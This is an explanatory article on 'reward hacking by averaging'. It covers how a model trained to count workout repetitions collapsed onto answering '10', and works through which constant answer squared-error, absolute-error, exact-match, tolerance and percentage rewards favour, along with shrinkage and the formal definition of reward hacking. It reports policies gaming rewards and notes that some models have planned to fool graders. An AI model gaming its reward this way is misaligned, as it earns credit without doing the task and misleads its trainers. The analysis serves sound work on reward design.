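# Reward hacking by averaging: how a policy earns accuracy reward with central values

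## Answering with the average instead of solving the task

Reward hacking by averaging is a failure of machine-learning training in which a model gives a typical number instead of working out the answer from its input, and still collects a good share of the available reward. Counting exercise repetitions in video is one example. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your VLM is not good at counting pushups*, trained a vision-language model (one that takes in images or video along with text) to count the repetitions in a workout clip. An exact count earned a reward of 1, and the reward fell as the error grew relative to the true count, to a minimum of 0.

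People like to exercise in sets of ten, so ten was the most common correct answer in the training clips. Answering "10" also earned a fair reward on most of the other clips, with 0.83 for a clip of 12 repetitions and 0.5 even for a clip of 20. Li and colleagues calculated that a model answering "10" to every clip would earn 0.651 per clip on average while being exactly right about one time in ten. In practice, some checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) answered "10" in 99% of samples.

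### Policy, reward and training

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. For each input, it gives every possible output a probability. Shown a certain clip, for example, it might say "10" three times in ten and "12" twice in ten. The reward is the number that a scoring rule assigns to an output.

Training repeats three steps. The policy samples one or more complete outputs, called rollouts, for an input. The scoring rule assigns each rollout a reward. An update to the model's parameters then makes high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on human preferences in much the same way, with a second model supplying the ratings.

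Whether an answer counts as well-scored often depends on what it is compared with. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of which Li's team used a variant, compares each output with other rollouts for the same input. An output that scores above the group's average becomes more likely and one that scores below it becomes less likely, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains. Suppose a clip shows 12 repetitions and the policy samples the answers 10, 11, 15 and 30. Under the reward described above, these earn 0.83, 0.92, 0.75 and 0, with an average of about 0.63. The update raises the probability of 10, 11 and 15, which are all wrong, without identifying 12 as the correct answer.

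Counting is a regression-style task, meaning that the answer is a number or a position and can be nearly right. Other examples are rating an essay from 1 to 10, estimating the probability of an event, and marking the moment in a film when a door opens.

Reward hacking is scoring highly in a way the designers did not want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces it to the fact that most scores are proxies. A passing test stands in for working code, and a user's rating for a helpful conversation. In the counting task, closeness to the true number stands in for having watched the clip and counted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe such scoring as a kind of compression, in which very different behaviours get the same score. An answer of "10" gets the same reward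 whether it comes from following the movement or from habit.

### What makes an accuracy reward loose

The term "accuracy reward" usually suggests a strict check. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes the accuracy reward in DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose success drew attention to such rewards, as depending on whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its unit tests. People also use the term more broadly, for rewards in regression-style tasks. An accuracy reward is loose for a given training set when one fixed answer can earn a good share of it.

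Suppose a task's correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a policy always answers 50. A partial-credit reward might start at 1 and fall by 0.01 for each point of error. The policy's average error is 25, so it earns 0.75 on average. A tolerance reward gives 1 for any answer within a fixed distance of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy earns an average of 0.2 with a tolerance of 10 points either way, and 0.5 with a tolerance of 25.

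Clustered answers can also raise the reward for a central guess, just as a lenient formula can. If two thirds of the correct answers lie between 40 and 60, always guessing 50 with the 10-point tolerance earns an average of 0.67 instead of 0.2, even though the reward formula is the same. Clustering helps even under an exact-match reward, which gives no credit for near misses. In the counting data, 103 of 968 clips had exactly ten repetitions, so always answering "10" would have earned an average of 0.106 per clip.

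Proofs seldom allow a middle answer, because there is no proof halfway between two others and no single text that a checker would accept for a thousand different theorems. The same is mostly true of programs, but they can earn partial credit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the mathematical reward in R1 as 1 or 0, and the reward for code as the share of test cases passed. The targets can therefore be bunched even though the setting looks exact. If most of the tests for a function expect the output "false", a program that returns "false" without reading its arguments collects most of the reward.

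Strict checking has its own weaknesses. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, so far without a training experiment, that matching only the final answer teaches models to guess and then verify, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was guessed or derived. A strict reward can also provide almost no training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a code-editing run with an all-or-nothing reward and very few successes. Within 30 training steps, the policy became almost deterministic and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, though a proper edit needed many lines. When every rollout in a group earns zero, comparing them gives no basis for preferring any of them. Unlike a collapse onto average values, this one occurred without any middling answer earning reward.

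So designers often choose a loose reward. Li and colleagues preferred proportional credit because a model that can rarely hit the exact count would otherwise get no usable signal, while near misses at least indicate how to improve. But proportional credit also gives some reward to a model that answers with the same number every time.

Answering "10" can stall training even though a policy that really counted would earn a higher reward, close to 1 rather than 0.651. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows in theory that a poor output can stall training in its vicinity when its reward is above what the policy currently earns on average and below the best available. Both conditions hold for "10" when the policy cannot yet count.

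### "Averaging" without an average

The word "averaging" is also imprecise, because it covers three central values that differ when the data are skewed. For example, seven clips with 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 45 repetitions have a mode (most common value) of 10, a median (middle value) of 12, and a mean of 17, which is higher because of the single clip of 45. The "10" in the counting experiment was a mode. The mean count in the test set that Li's team built was 17, and a policy that always gave that number would have been exactly right far less often.

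The policy is not given the list of correct answers and does not have to compute their average. Any averaging happens through training, because an answer that does tolerably on most inputs keeps receiving reward across many updates. The policy does not even have to find the central answer by trial and error, since the model that Li and colleagues started from already clustered its answers around ten before any reinforcement learning.

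A policy also does not have to intend to cheat for its behaviour to count as reward hacking. Some recent models have written out plans to fool the grader, but Rogero remarks that earlier, simpler systems found high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident" and that training then reinforced it. A habit of saying "10" fits the simpler description well enough. The US standards agency NIST takes a similar view of cheating in AI evaluations. The validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's state of mind (if any).

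### Three things called collapse

Researchers use "collapse", "mean collapse" and "mode collapse" for at least three different outcomes, and the names overlap badly.

One kind of collapse is the constant answer, in which the policy outputs "10", or something very near it, whatever the clip shows. This kind is the main subject here, and "collapse" without qualification refers to it. A constant answer needn't be a central value, though. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two rollouts from a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward, which a rollout earns by agreeing with the others. One problem asks for a quantity of sucrose and the other for the top speed of a wheel. In both, the reasoning reaches the correct result but the final answer is 0, which isn't any kind of average for these problems. Any shared answer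 would have earned the reward, so a constant answer alone does not show that training rewarded closeness to the target.

Another central value is the conditional mean, the average correct answer among cases with the same input information. Suppose a certain kind of viewer is equally likely to leave a video after 5 seconds or watch all 60. A predictor trained to minimise squared error will predict 32.5 seconds for that viewer, when almost nobody stops watching. *FlowTime* (2026), a paper on predicting watch time, calls this "mean collapse" and proves that the probability of the predicted value goes to zero as the likely outcomes move further apart relative to the spread around each. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about predicting the next state of a scene. When there are two possible futures, the squared-error prediction lies halfway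 between them and matches neither.

A predictor that returns the conditional mean may be making full use of its input, returning different numbers for different viewers. The conditional mean is the same as the overall mean for every input only when the predictor can extract nothing useful from the input. This overlap probably explains some of the confusion in the names. The results on conditional means come from supervised learning, where the training signal is the error against a known target, so applying them to a policy that samples answers and receives rewards is an inference.

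Training can also reduce the variety among repeated samples for a single input. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbouring points share a colour. They compared a 3-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which rewards are checked exactly. Across five kinds of problem and three training methods, the model's correct solutions became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test prompts in more than one way; after training, that number was as low as 22, depending on the method. Accuracy generally held steady or improved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a related effect, in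 which a model becomes more likely to succeed on a single try but less likely to succeed at least once in a large number of tries.

Li's team and d'Aliberti's team both use the term "mode collapse", but they mean different things by "mode". Li's team means the most common count in the dataset, while d'Aliberti's team means one of several distinct correct solutions to a problem. A policy that has collapsed in d'Aliberti's sense may still solve every problem correctly and give a different answer to each, unlike a policy that always gives the same answer.

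Evidence for one of these outcomes is therefore not evidence for the others, and an identity from information theory makes the reason fairly exact. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, apply it to the reasoning text that language-model agents write during training. With X for the input and Z for the text,

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The left side is the total variety of what the policy writes. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the text depends on the input, and H(Z | X) measures how much the text varies when the input stays the same.

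The identity also holds when Z is a number. For a policy that always answers "10", both terms on the right are zero. For one that gives a single, different answer to each clip, the last term is zero and the mutual information is large. A policy that picks at random among 8, 10 and 12, whatever the clip, has plenty of variety but no dependence on the video. *RAGEN-2* reports a similar pattern in text, where reasoning looks varied for any one input but is interchangeable between inputs. In those experiments, the best measure of dependence on the input correlated positively with final task performance (0.39), while measures of variety correlated weakly and negatively (between −0.11 and −0.14). These correlations concern reasoning text and may not hold for numerical answers. But the identity implies that variety among repeated samples would fall both for a policy that has learned to count and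 for one that has settled on "10".

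## Which central value each reward favours

The best constant answer for a policy that ignores its input depends on the reward function and on the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of correct answers over the whole dataset. Let Y be the correct answer to a randomly chosen input, and let r(c, Y) be the reward for answering c. The best constant answer is the c with the highest expected reward, E[r(c, Y)].

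Random guessing cannot beat the best constant answer. A policy that answers "10" to half the clips and "14" to the other half, without looking at them, earns the average of what the two constants earn, which is never more than the better of the two. *The Prediction Advantage* (El-Yaniv, Geifman and Wiener, 2017) also reduces random guessing to constant answers, and derives the best constant for exact match, squared error and absolute error. Statisticians call this problem point forecasting, where a forecaster must summarize an uncertain quantity in one number. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) also covers tolerance scores and percentage errors.

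Gneiting works with losses, which a forecaster tries to minimise, and a reward is a loss with the sign reversed. Adding a fixed amount to a score, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the best answer. So the same constant is best under the rewards "minus the error" and "1 minus a hundredth of the error".

The seven clips from the earlier example, with 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 45 repetitions, show how far apart the favoured answers can be.

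### Squared error and absolute error

Write μ for the mean of the correct answers. The expected squared error of a constant c splits into two parts:

$$E[(c-Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (c-\mu)^2$$

The variance does not depend on c, and the second part is zero when c equals μ, so squared error favours the mean. The mean of the seven clips is 17, which gives an average squared error of about 144. Without the clip of 45, the mean would be 12.3.

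Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, give minus the squared error as a standard pointwise reward (one that scores each rollout separately) for language models that predict numbers. They add that such a reward penalises variation among the samples for one input. By the same identity with the roles exchanged, the expected squared error of the samples for a fixed target is the squared error of their average plus their variance, so spread lowers the reward even when the average is exactly right.

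Absolute error favours the median, and a counting argument shows why. Raising the answer from 11 to 12 takes it one step further from the three clips with 8, 10 and 10 repetitions and one step closer to the other four, so the total error falls by 1. Raising it again, from 12 to 13, moves it away from four clips and towards three, so the total error rises by 1. In general,

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,E|c-Y| = P(Y<c) - P(Y>c)$$

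and the best answer is the point where the two probabilities balance. Only the number of targets on each side matters, not their distance. The longest clip could have 450 repetitions instead of 45 and the best constant would still be 12.

### Exact match and tolerance

Under an exact-match reward, always answering c earns P(Y = c) on average, so the best constant answer is the mode. In the example, the mode is 10, which earns 2/7, or about 0.29, per clip.

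Many scores favour the mean or the median. By contrast, Heinrich-Mertsching (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, notes that for count data, exact match is essentially the only score that always makes the mode the best answer. Other scores can still favour the mode of a particular dataset by coincidence, so if a policy settles on the most common value, that is only weak evidence about which reward trained it.

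Under a tolerance reward that accepts errors of up to δ, the expected reward of a constant is

$$P(c-\delta \le Y \le c+\delta)$$

which is the share of targets inside a window of width 2δ centred on c. The best constant is the centre of the fullest window. People sometimes say informally that a tolerance score favours the mode, and both Gneiting and *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) correct this. The fullest window need not have the most common value at its centre, or indeed any value that occurs in the data.

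In the seven clips, a tolerance of 3 favours an answer of 11, because five of the seven counts fall between 8 and 14, although no clip has 11 repetitions. A tolerance of 6 favours 14, because six counts fall between 8 and 20. At a tolerance of 18.5, an answer of 26.5 earns full reward on all seven clips, although it is more than twice the median.

The informal claim is nearly right when the window is narrow. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* gives conditions under which the best answer approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks to zero. For whole-number targets, *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) notes that the window containing the most probability agrees with the mode once the tolerance is below one half, so exact match is a special case of a tolerance reward.

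*On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) reinterprets an earlier simulation study and finds that the narrow window containing the most sample points can be a poor guide to the window containing the most probability in the underlying distribution. With a tight tolerance and a modest training set, the best constant may therefore depend heavily on which few targets happened to fall close together.

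Some designers measure tolerance as a ratio. Gneiting discusses a proposal from survival analysis that counts a predicted lifetime as correct if the true one lies between half and twice the prediction, so a prediction of two months is correct for any lifetime from one to four months. This window has a fixed width on a logarithmic scale. Under this rule, any answer from 10 to 16 would be correct for six of the seven clips.

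### Percentage error

The percentage error |c − Y|/Y is an absolute error with a weight of 1/Y. The balancing argument for the median still works, except that each target counts in proportion to its weight. The best constant is therefore a weighted median, the point where the targets below and above have equal total weight. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) extends the equivalence between percentage error and weighted absolute error from constants to regression models.

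The weights for the seven clips are 0.125, 0.1, 0.1, 0.083, 0.071, 0.05 and 0.022, which add up to about 0.552. The running total passes half of this sum at the second of the two 10-repetition clips, so the best constant is 10, below the ordinary median of 12. Smaller targets get more weight, so the weighted median can't lie above the ordinary one, and on spread-out data it usually lies below.

Percentage error pulls answers downward because a positive answer that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while an answer that is too high has no such limit. Answering 17 gives an error of 112% for a clip of 8 repetitions, but only 62% for the clip of 45. The textbook chapter *Error measures* warns that small targets dominate the average percentage error and give forecasters an incentive to bias their forecasts downward.

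The table shows how four candidate answers score on the seven clips. Lower is better in the first, second and last columns, which give average errors. The third and fourth columns give the share of correct answers, so higher is better.

| Constant answer | Squared error | Absolute error | Exact match | Within 3 | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 192.7 | 7.57 | **0.29** | 0.57 | **28%** |
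| 11 | 179.7 | 7.43 | 0 | **0.71** | 30% |
| 12 | 168.7 | **7.29** | 0.14 | 0.57 | 31% |
| 17 | **143.7** | 8.86 | 0 | 0.29 | 56% |

Exact match and percentage error favour the same answer, 10, only by coincidence. If the counts were 8, 10, 11, 12, 20, 20 and 45, exact match would favour 20 and percentage error would favour 11, while the median would still be 12.

Some people divide the error by the answer instead of the target. This reverses the weighting, and Gneiting shows that the reward then favours a weighted median in which large targets count for more. With the original seven clips, the best constant answer rises from 10 to 20.

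A constant forecast can score better than an informed one when the score favours a different central value from the one the informed forecaster gives. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and gave the true conditional mean each day, while another always said 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The constant had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and its percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the informed forecaster's.

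The informed forecaster lost to the constant on absolute error because it gave a mean, while absolute error favours the median. A forecaster with the same knowledge that gave the conditional median scored 0.86, so the information was still useful. On percentage error, the best forecast was always the smallest positive number available, whatever the forecaster knew about the day, because the simulated prices could come so close to zero.

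### Rewards with a floor

Training rewards often have a floor of 0, however wrong the answer is. Li and colleagues used a counting reward based on percentage error. With that reward, the floor removes the incentive to answer with a tiny number, because an answer near zero earns almost nothing on every clip.

A floor also changes which targets affect the best constant. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, used a partial-credit reward of the form

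$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1-\left(\frac{|c-Y|}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

to train language models to predict how long a New York transit delay would last. They wanted a bounded reward because a few very long delays can destabilise training if the penalty grows without limit.

The central value this formula favours depends on its two settings, α and δ. With δ = 40, none of the seven clips is far enough from a sensible answer for the floor to apply, so the best constant is the median, 12, if α is 1, and the mean, 17, if α is 2. With δ = 5, the clips of 20 and 45 repetitions are too far from any answer near the other five to contribute any reward. The best constant is then the median of those five counts, 10, if α is 1, and their mean, 10.8, if α is 2. Fang and colleagues point out that the formula becomes a tolerance reward as α grows very large.

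So the name of an error measure is not enough to predict which value a collapsed policy will settle on. For example, a "squared-error reward" with a low cut-off for large errors may favour a value far from the overall mean.

### How much better a solver does

The best constant matters for training mainly in comparison with what a policy could earn by doing the task. If the targets follow a normal distribution with mean μ, the choice of score hardly affects which constant is best. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* notes that squared and absolute error favour the same forecast when the distribution is symmetric, and for a normal distribution, the window of a given width that contains the most targets is also centred on μ.

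A constant answer of μ is within the tolerance δ with probability

$$2\Phi(\delta/\sigma)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Now take a solver, meaning a policy that works out its answer from the input. Its answers are right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation τ. It earns

$$2\Phi(\delta/\tau)-1$$

The two formulas differ only in the spread. The expected rewards below assume that the solver's errors are half as large as the spread of the targets (τ = σ/2).

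| Tolerance δ | Constant answer | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.25σ | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.5σ | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| σ | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 2σ | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The solver's lead in average reward is small when the tolerance is very wide or very tight. With a wide tolerance, nearly every answer near the middle counts as correct. With a very tight one, both policies miss most of the time. The solver still succeeds about twice as often, but at a tolerance of 0.1σ its average reward is only 0.08 higher. The lead is largest, at 0.32, when the tolerance is about 0.68σ.

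A better solver gains more from a tighter tolerance. Setting the derivative of the lead to zero gives the most discriminating width:

$$\delta^2 = \frac{2\ln(\sigma/\tau)}{1/\tau^2-1/\sigma^2}$$

For a solver whose errors are a tenth of the targets' spread, the best tolerance is about 0.22σ, where the solver earns 0.97 and the constant earns 0.17. For a solver whose errors are nine tenths of the spread, the best tolerance is about 0.95σ, and even there the solver leads by only 0.05.

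Once τ reaches σ, the solver's lead over the constant disappears at every tolerance, even though its answers still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the correct ones. With larger errors, the solver earns less than the constant. For example, if τ is 1.2σ and the tolerance is σ, the solver earns 0.60 and the constant 0.68, though an estimate that mixes the evidence with the mean could beat both. A policy that has only begun to learn the task can therefore earn more under this reward by ignoring the input.

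Partial credit has a version of the same problem when its scale is wide compared with the spread of the targets. If the targets have a standard deviation of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the reward is 1 minus a hundredth of the absolute error, the constant earns about 0.92. The solver, whose average error is half as large, earns about 0.96, only 0.04 more.

A tolerance reward can score a forecast that ignores a regular pattern as highly as one that follows it. *Error measures* gives an example where monthly demand alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 is always off by 1, while a forecast that follows the alternation but runs half a unit low is always off by 0.5. Absolute error favours the second forecast, but a tolerance reward with δ = 1 would give both full marks every month.

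### Transit delays

Fang and colleagues' results can be used to check this on real, heavily skewed data. The 21,092 delays they studied had a median of 13 minutes and a mean of 42.6. They compared trained language models with a baseline that always predicted the mean duration in the training data. The table shows the share of predictions within each tolerance for that baseline and for Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning.

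| Tolerance | Always the mean | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.031 | 0.471 |
| 10 minutes | 0.074 | 0.601 |
| 30 minutes | 0.376 | 0.791 |
| 60 minutes | 0.914 | 0.868 |
| 120 minutes | 0.947 | 0.931 |

When the window widens to 60 minutes either side of the mean, the constant scores higher than the trained model. That window extends below zero, so it includes every short delay, and most delays are short. A window of 30 minutes either side starts at about 12 or 13 minutes and misses roughly half of them.

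At tight tolerances, comparing the trained model with the mean overstates the model's advantage, because other constants score much higher than the mean. Half of all delays last 13 minutes or less, so a policy that always answered 10 would be within 10 minutes at least half the time. The mean scores 0.074 at that tolerance, and the four trained models in the main comparison score between 0.578 and 0.637. Their lead over the best constant is therefore at most 0.14 and could be much smaller.

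Squared error reverses the ranking. All four trained models had a lower average absolute error than the constant mean, at 38 to 40 minutes against 51, but a higher average squared error, at about 18,800 to 19,600 against 17,600. A few very bad predictions can produce this pattern. These test scores show what a constant could earn, but they don't show that a policy collapsed onto one.

When Fang and colleagues widened the training reward by raising δ from 10 to 30 minutes in their best configuration for the 5-minute measure, the share of predictions within 5 minutes fell by a relative 11.3%, while the average absolute error improved by 2.9%. The wider reward thus made predictions less precise for short delays but slightly reduced errors overall.

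### A click in the middle of the screen

The same reasoning applies to positions in two dimensions, such as where an agent should click on a screen. *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that operates apps from screenshots. The reward for a click is 1 − d, where d is the straight-line distance between the predicted and correct points.

Suppose that the screen is a square with sides of length 1 and that the correct points are spread evenly over it. A reward of one minus distance favours the point with the smallest average distance to the targets. Gneiting notes that this is the customary definition of a median in several dimensions. For an evenly filled square, it is the centre. The average distance from the centre to a random point is

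$$\frac{\sqrt{2}+\ln(1+\sqrt{2})}{6} \approx 0.383$$

so a policy that always clicks the centre earns about 0.62 per click. Clicking at random earns about 0.48, and always clicking the same corner about 0.23.

Other parts of the reward can make the centre look even better. Zhou and colleagues add one point for correct formatting and one for choosing the right type of action, such as a click instead of a scroll. With distances on the unit-square scale, a central click that earned both points would score 2.62 out of 3. A tolerance reward that counted only clicks within 0.1 of the target would give the centre much less, about 0.03, which is the same as any other point at least 0.1 from the edge.

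The 0.62 figure is a calculation, not an observed collapse. Zhou and colleagues' trained agent reached 65.5% location accuracy on AndroidControl, a benchmark of phone tasks. A fixed click in the middle of the screen could hardly match that accuracy.

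## When a central answer is correct and when it is reward hacking

A central answer is sometimes the best answer. If a workout clip shows only a black screen, no policy can count the repetitions, and the mean count gives the lowest expected squared error. If the clip clearly shows 14 push-ups, giving the mean is a failure. Most training data lie between these extremes, so whether a central answer is correct or reward hacking depends on how much information the input contains and how much of it the policy can use.

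### What the input can tell

Write X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The law of total variance splits the spread of the correct answers into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)] + \operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid X])$$

The first part is the spread among cases with the same input. The second part is the variance of the conditional mean, E[Y | X], across inputs.

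A policy that always answers the overall mean has an expected squared error equal to the left side. A policy that answers the conditional mean reduces this error to the first part on the right. No rule based on X can do better, because the mean is the best single answer for a group of cases that look alike. The second part is therefore the most a policy can reduce its error by using the input, and it is zero when the screen is black.

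Even crude information can greatly reduce a policy's error. Suppose that, of the seven clips with 8, 10, 10, 12, 14, 20 and 45 repetitions, the four with the lowest counts are short and the other three are long. A policy that cannot count repetitions but can tell short clips from long ones should answer 10 for the short clips and 26.3 for the long ones. This lowers its average squared error from 143.7 to 78.4.

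Some real training clips provide little more information than the black screen. In *PushupBench*, where a model learned to answer "10" to nearly every workout clip, 540 of the 968 initial training clips came from a collection of short, fast videos. The model saw five frames per second, which gave it fewer than three frames per repetition in 46.4% of those 540 clips. The theoretical minimum for counting is two. For these clips, roughly a quarter of the training set, an answer near the middle may have been close to the best possible from the frames available.

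### Moving an uncertain count towards the mean

A policy that can read the input only roughly should also lean towards the centre. Suppose the correct answers have mean μ and variance σ², and the policy's reading Z is the correct answer plus an independent error with mean zero and the same variance, σ². Answering Z gives an expected squared error of σ². Ignoring Z and answering μ also gives σ². An answer that goes a share w of the way from μ to Z has an expected squared error of

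$$(1-w)^2\sigma^2 + w^2\sigma^2$$

The first term comes from real differences between the targets that are missing from the answer, and the second from reading errors that remain in it. The sum is smallest at w = 1/2, where it is σ²/2. If the mean count is 15 and the policy reads 25, its best answer is 20.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. For a reading with error variance τ², the best share is

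$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

A worse reading of the input deserves less weight, but it still deserves some weight if it carries any information. A weak solver should therefore move its answers towards the centre while still using the input.

Shrinkage also helps the solver whose errors are 1.2 times the spread of the targets. At a tolerance of σ, that solver earned 0.60, less than the constant's 0.68. If it keeps 41% of each reading's distance from the mean, the fraction given by the formula, it earns about 0.81.

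The equal-variance example also makes R², a common measure of whether predictions follow the targets, harder to interpret. R² is one minus the squared error divided by the squared error of always answering the mean, so always answering the mean scores 0. In the example, the raw reading also scores 0, while the shrunken answer scores 0.5. In *PushupBench*, the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had R² scores of 0.01 and 0.00, which are equally compatible with nearly constant answers and with real but very noisy counts.

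The correctly shrunken answers have half the variance of the targets, so they should bunch around the middle. Bunching therefore doesn't prove a fault either, but a slope test can tell the right amount of shrinkage from too much.

### When the average of two correct answers is wrong

Shrinkage relies on the assumption that being nearer to the target is always better. In some tasks, several separate answers are correct but the values between them are not.

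Bishop's 1994 report *Mixture Density Networks* illustrated this with a two-jointed robot arm. The arm can reach many points in two poses, with the elbow bent one way or the other. A network trained to predict the joint angles with squared error learns the average of the two poses, which can put the hand away from the target. Suppose both links of the arm are 1 metre long and the target is 1.41 metres away. In one pose, the shoulder turns 45 degrees left of the target and the elbow bends 90 degrees right. The other pose is the mirror image. Averaging the angles gives a straight arm, so the hand overshoots the target by 59 centimetres.

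Bishop's remedy was a network that outputs a mixture of bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight, so it can represent both poses separately.

Blurred images have the same cause. If a sharp edge could lie in either of two places, the average of the two pictures has a grey band between those places, and predicting that band gives a lower expected squared error per pixel than predicting either picture. Current image generators mostly avoid this by sampling one picture instead of averaging all the plausible ones. Machine-learned weather models trained on squared error also smooth out storms whose positions are uncertain. Newer systems, including the ensemble that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put into operation in 2025, produce several distinct forecasts instead. The smooth map can still have a lower squared error than a sharp one, so whether it is a worse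 forecast depends on what it is used for.

The examples above are all supervised. In reinforcement learning, what a policy gains by averaging depends on the reward. For the viewer who is equally likely to leave after 5 seconds or watch all 60, squared error favours the midpoint, 32.5, but absolute error favours no answer from 5 to 60, because they all average an error of 27.5 seconds. If the reward accepts any answer within 10 seconds of the actual watch time, 32.5 earns nothing, while 5 or 60 earns 0.5 on average. If the tolerance is 30 seconds, 32.5 earns full reward every time, even though the viewer never stops at 32.5 seconds.

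For the robot arm, designers can remove the problem by scoring the position of the hand instead of the joint angles. Both poses then earn full reward and the average pose earns less, so the policy can learn to output either one.

### Two policies ranked in opposite order

Whether a central answer deserves the name "reward hacking" depends partly on the definition. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal one. They distinguish a proxy reward, which training uses, from a true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Write J for the expected reward of a policy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

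$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the training reward and makes the outcome worse.

The seven clips supply such a pair. Here the true reward is exact correctness, and the proxy is the proportional counting reward. A policy might follow the movement but, on two clips, count every repetition twice, once on the way down and once on the way up. A doubled count is wrong by 100%, so it earns no reward.

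| Policy | Average counting reward | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "10" | 0.717 | 2 of 7 |
| Counts five clips correctly, doubles two | 0.714 | 5 of 7 |
| Counts every clip correctly | 1 | 7 of 7 |

Under the counting reward, the constant policy scores slightly higher than a policy that is right more than twice as often. The perfect counter scores highest under both rewards, so the ranking reverses only between imperfect policies.

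A tolerance reward can also produce a reversal. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a bell-shaped true reward and a step-shaped proxy, which is similar to using a tolerance reward when the designers care how close each answer is. Suppose one policy is always 9 points off, while another is exactly right half the time and 11 points off the other half. With a tolerance of 10, the first policy earns 1 on average and the second earns 0.5. Under a partial-credit reward that falls steadily to zero at 20 points, the second policy scores higher, with 0.725 against 0.55.

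The definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy, including random ones, then two rewards that each rank some policies above others are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. Restricting the set can help. They also state that for any finite set, there is a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair, because it treats some of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this finite-set result by adding a condition. In a one-answer task, the condition excludes sets where every policy mixes the same two ways of answering.

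Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking in practice. Hackability is therefore weak evidence that a particular constant answer is reward hacking. A more useful test is whether the reward ranks that constant above a truly better policy that the learner could have reached.

### Three kinds of constant answer

**The input carries no information.** With a black screen, policies can differ only in what they guess. If the designers want low squared error and train on squared error, the mean is the correct answer. If the training reward differs from the one they want, the two can still rank guesses in opposite orders, which is the reversal described in the formal definition. On the seven clips, for example, a guess of 12 scores better than 10 on absolute error but worse on exact match. Even so, few people would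 call a guess of 12 a hack when there was nothing to count. Designers have a stronger objection if they want the policy to admit that it cannot see the clip, because a guess earns partial credit and an admission may earn none.

**The input contains the information needed, but the learner is too weak to use it.** *PushupBench* analysed 23,040 rollouts from an early training run. Excluding rollouts that relied on on-screen text, the model was exactly right in 31.1% of rollouts for clips with one to five repetitions, 0.8% for 11 to 15, and none for 16 to 20. A perfect counter would earn more reward than always answering "10" and would also be right more often, so the reward ranks those two policies correctly. If the learner can reach only constants and wild guesses, "10" may both earn the most reward and be right most often. Training has failed to produce a counter, but the reward has not ranked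 a worse policy above a better one.

**A solver is available but earns less than the constant.** Whether answering with the constant is reward hacking depends on why the solver earns less. The policy that doubles two of its counts is better at the task, by the designers' measure, than answering "10" every time. A reward that favours "10" over it is therefore hackable in Skalse's sense, and a policy that switches from counting to "10" has hacked it. By contrast, the noisy solver whose errors are 1.2 times the spread of the targets gives raw answers that are worse than the constant under squared error and at every tolerance, so by those measures the constant's higher reward is correct.

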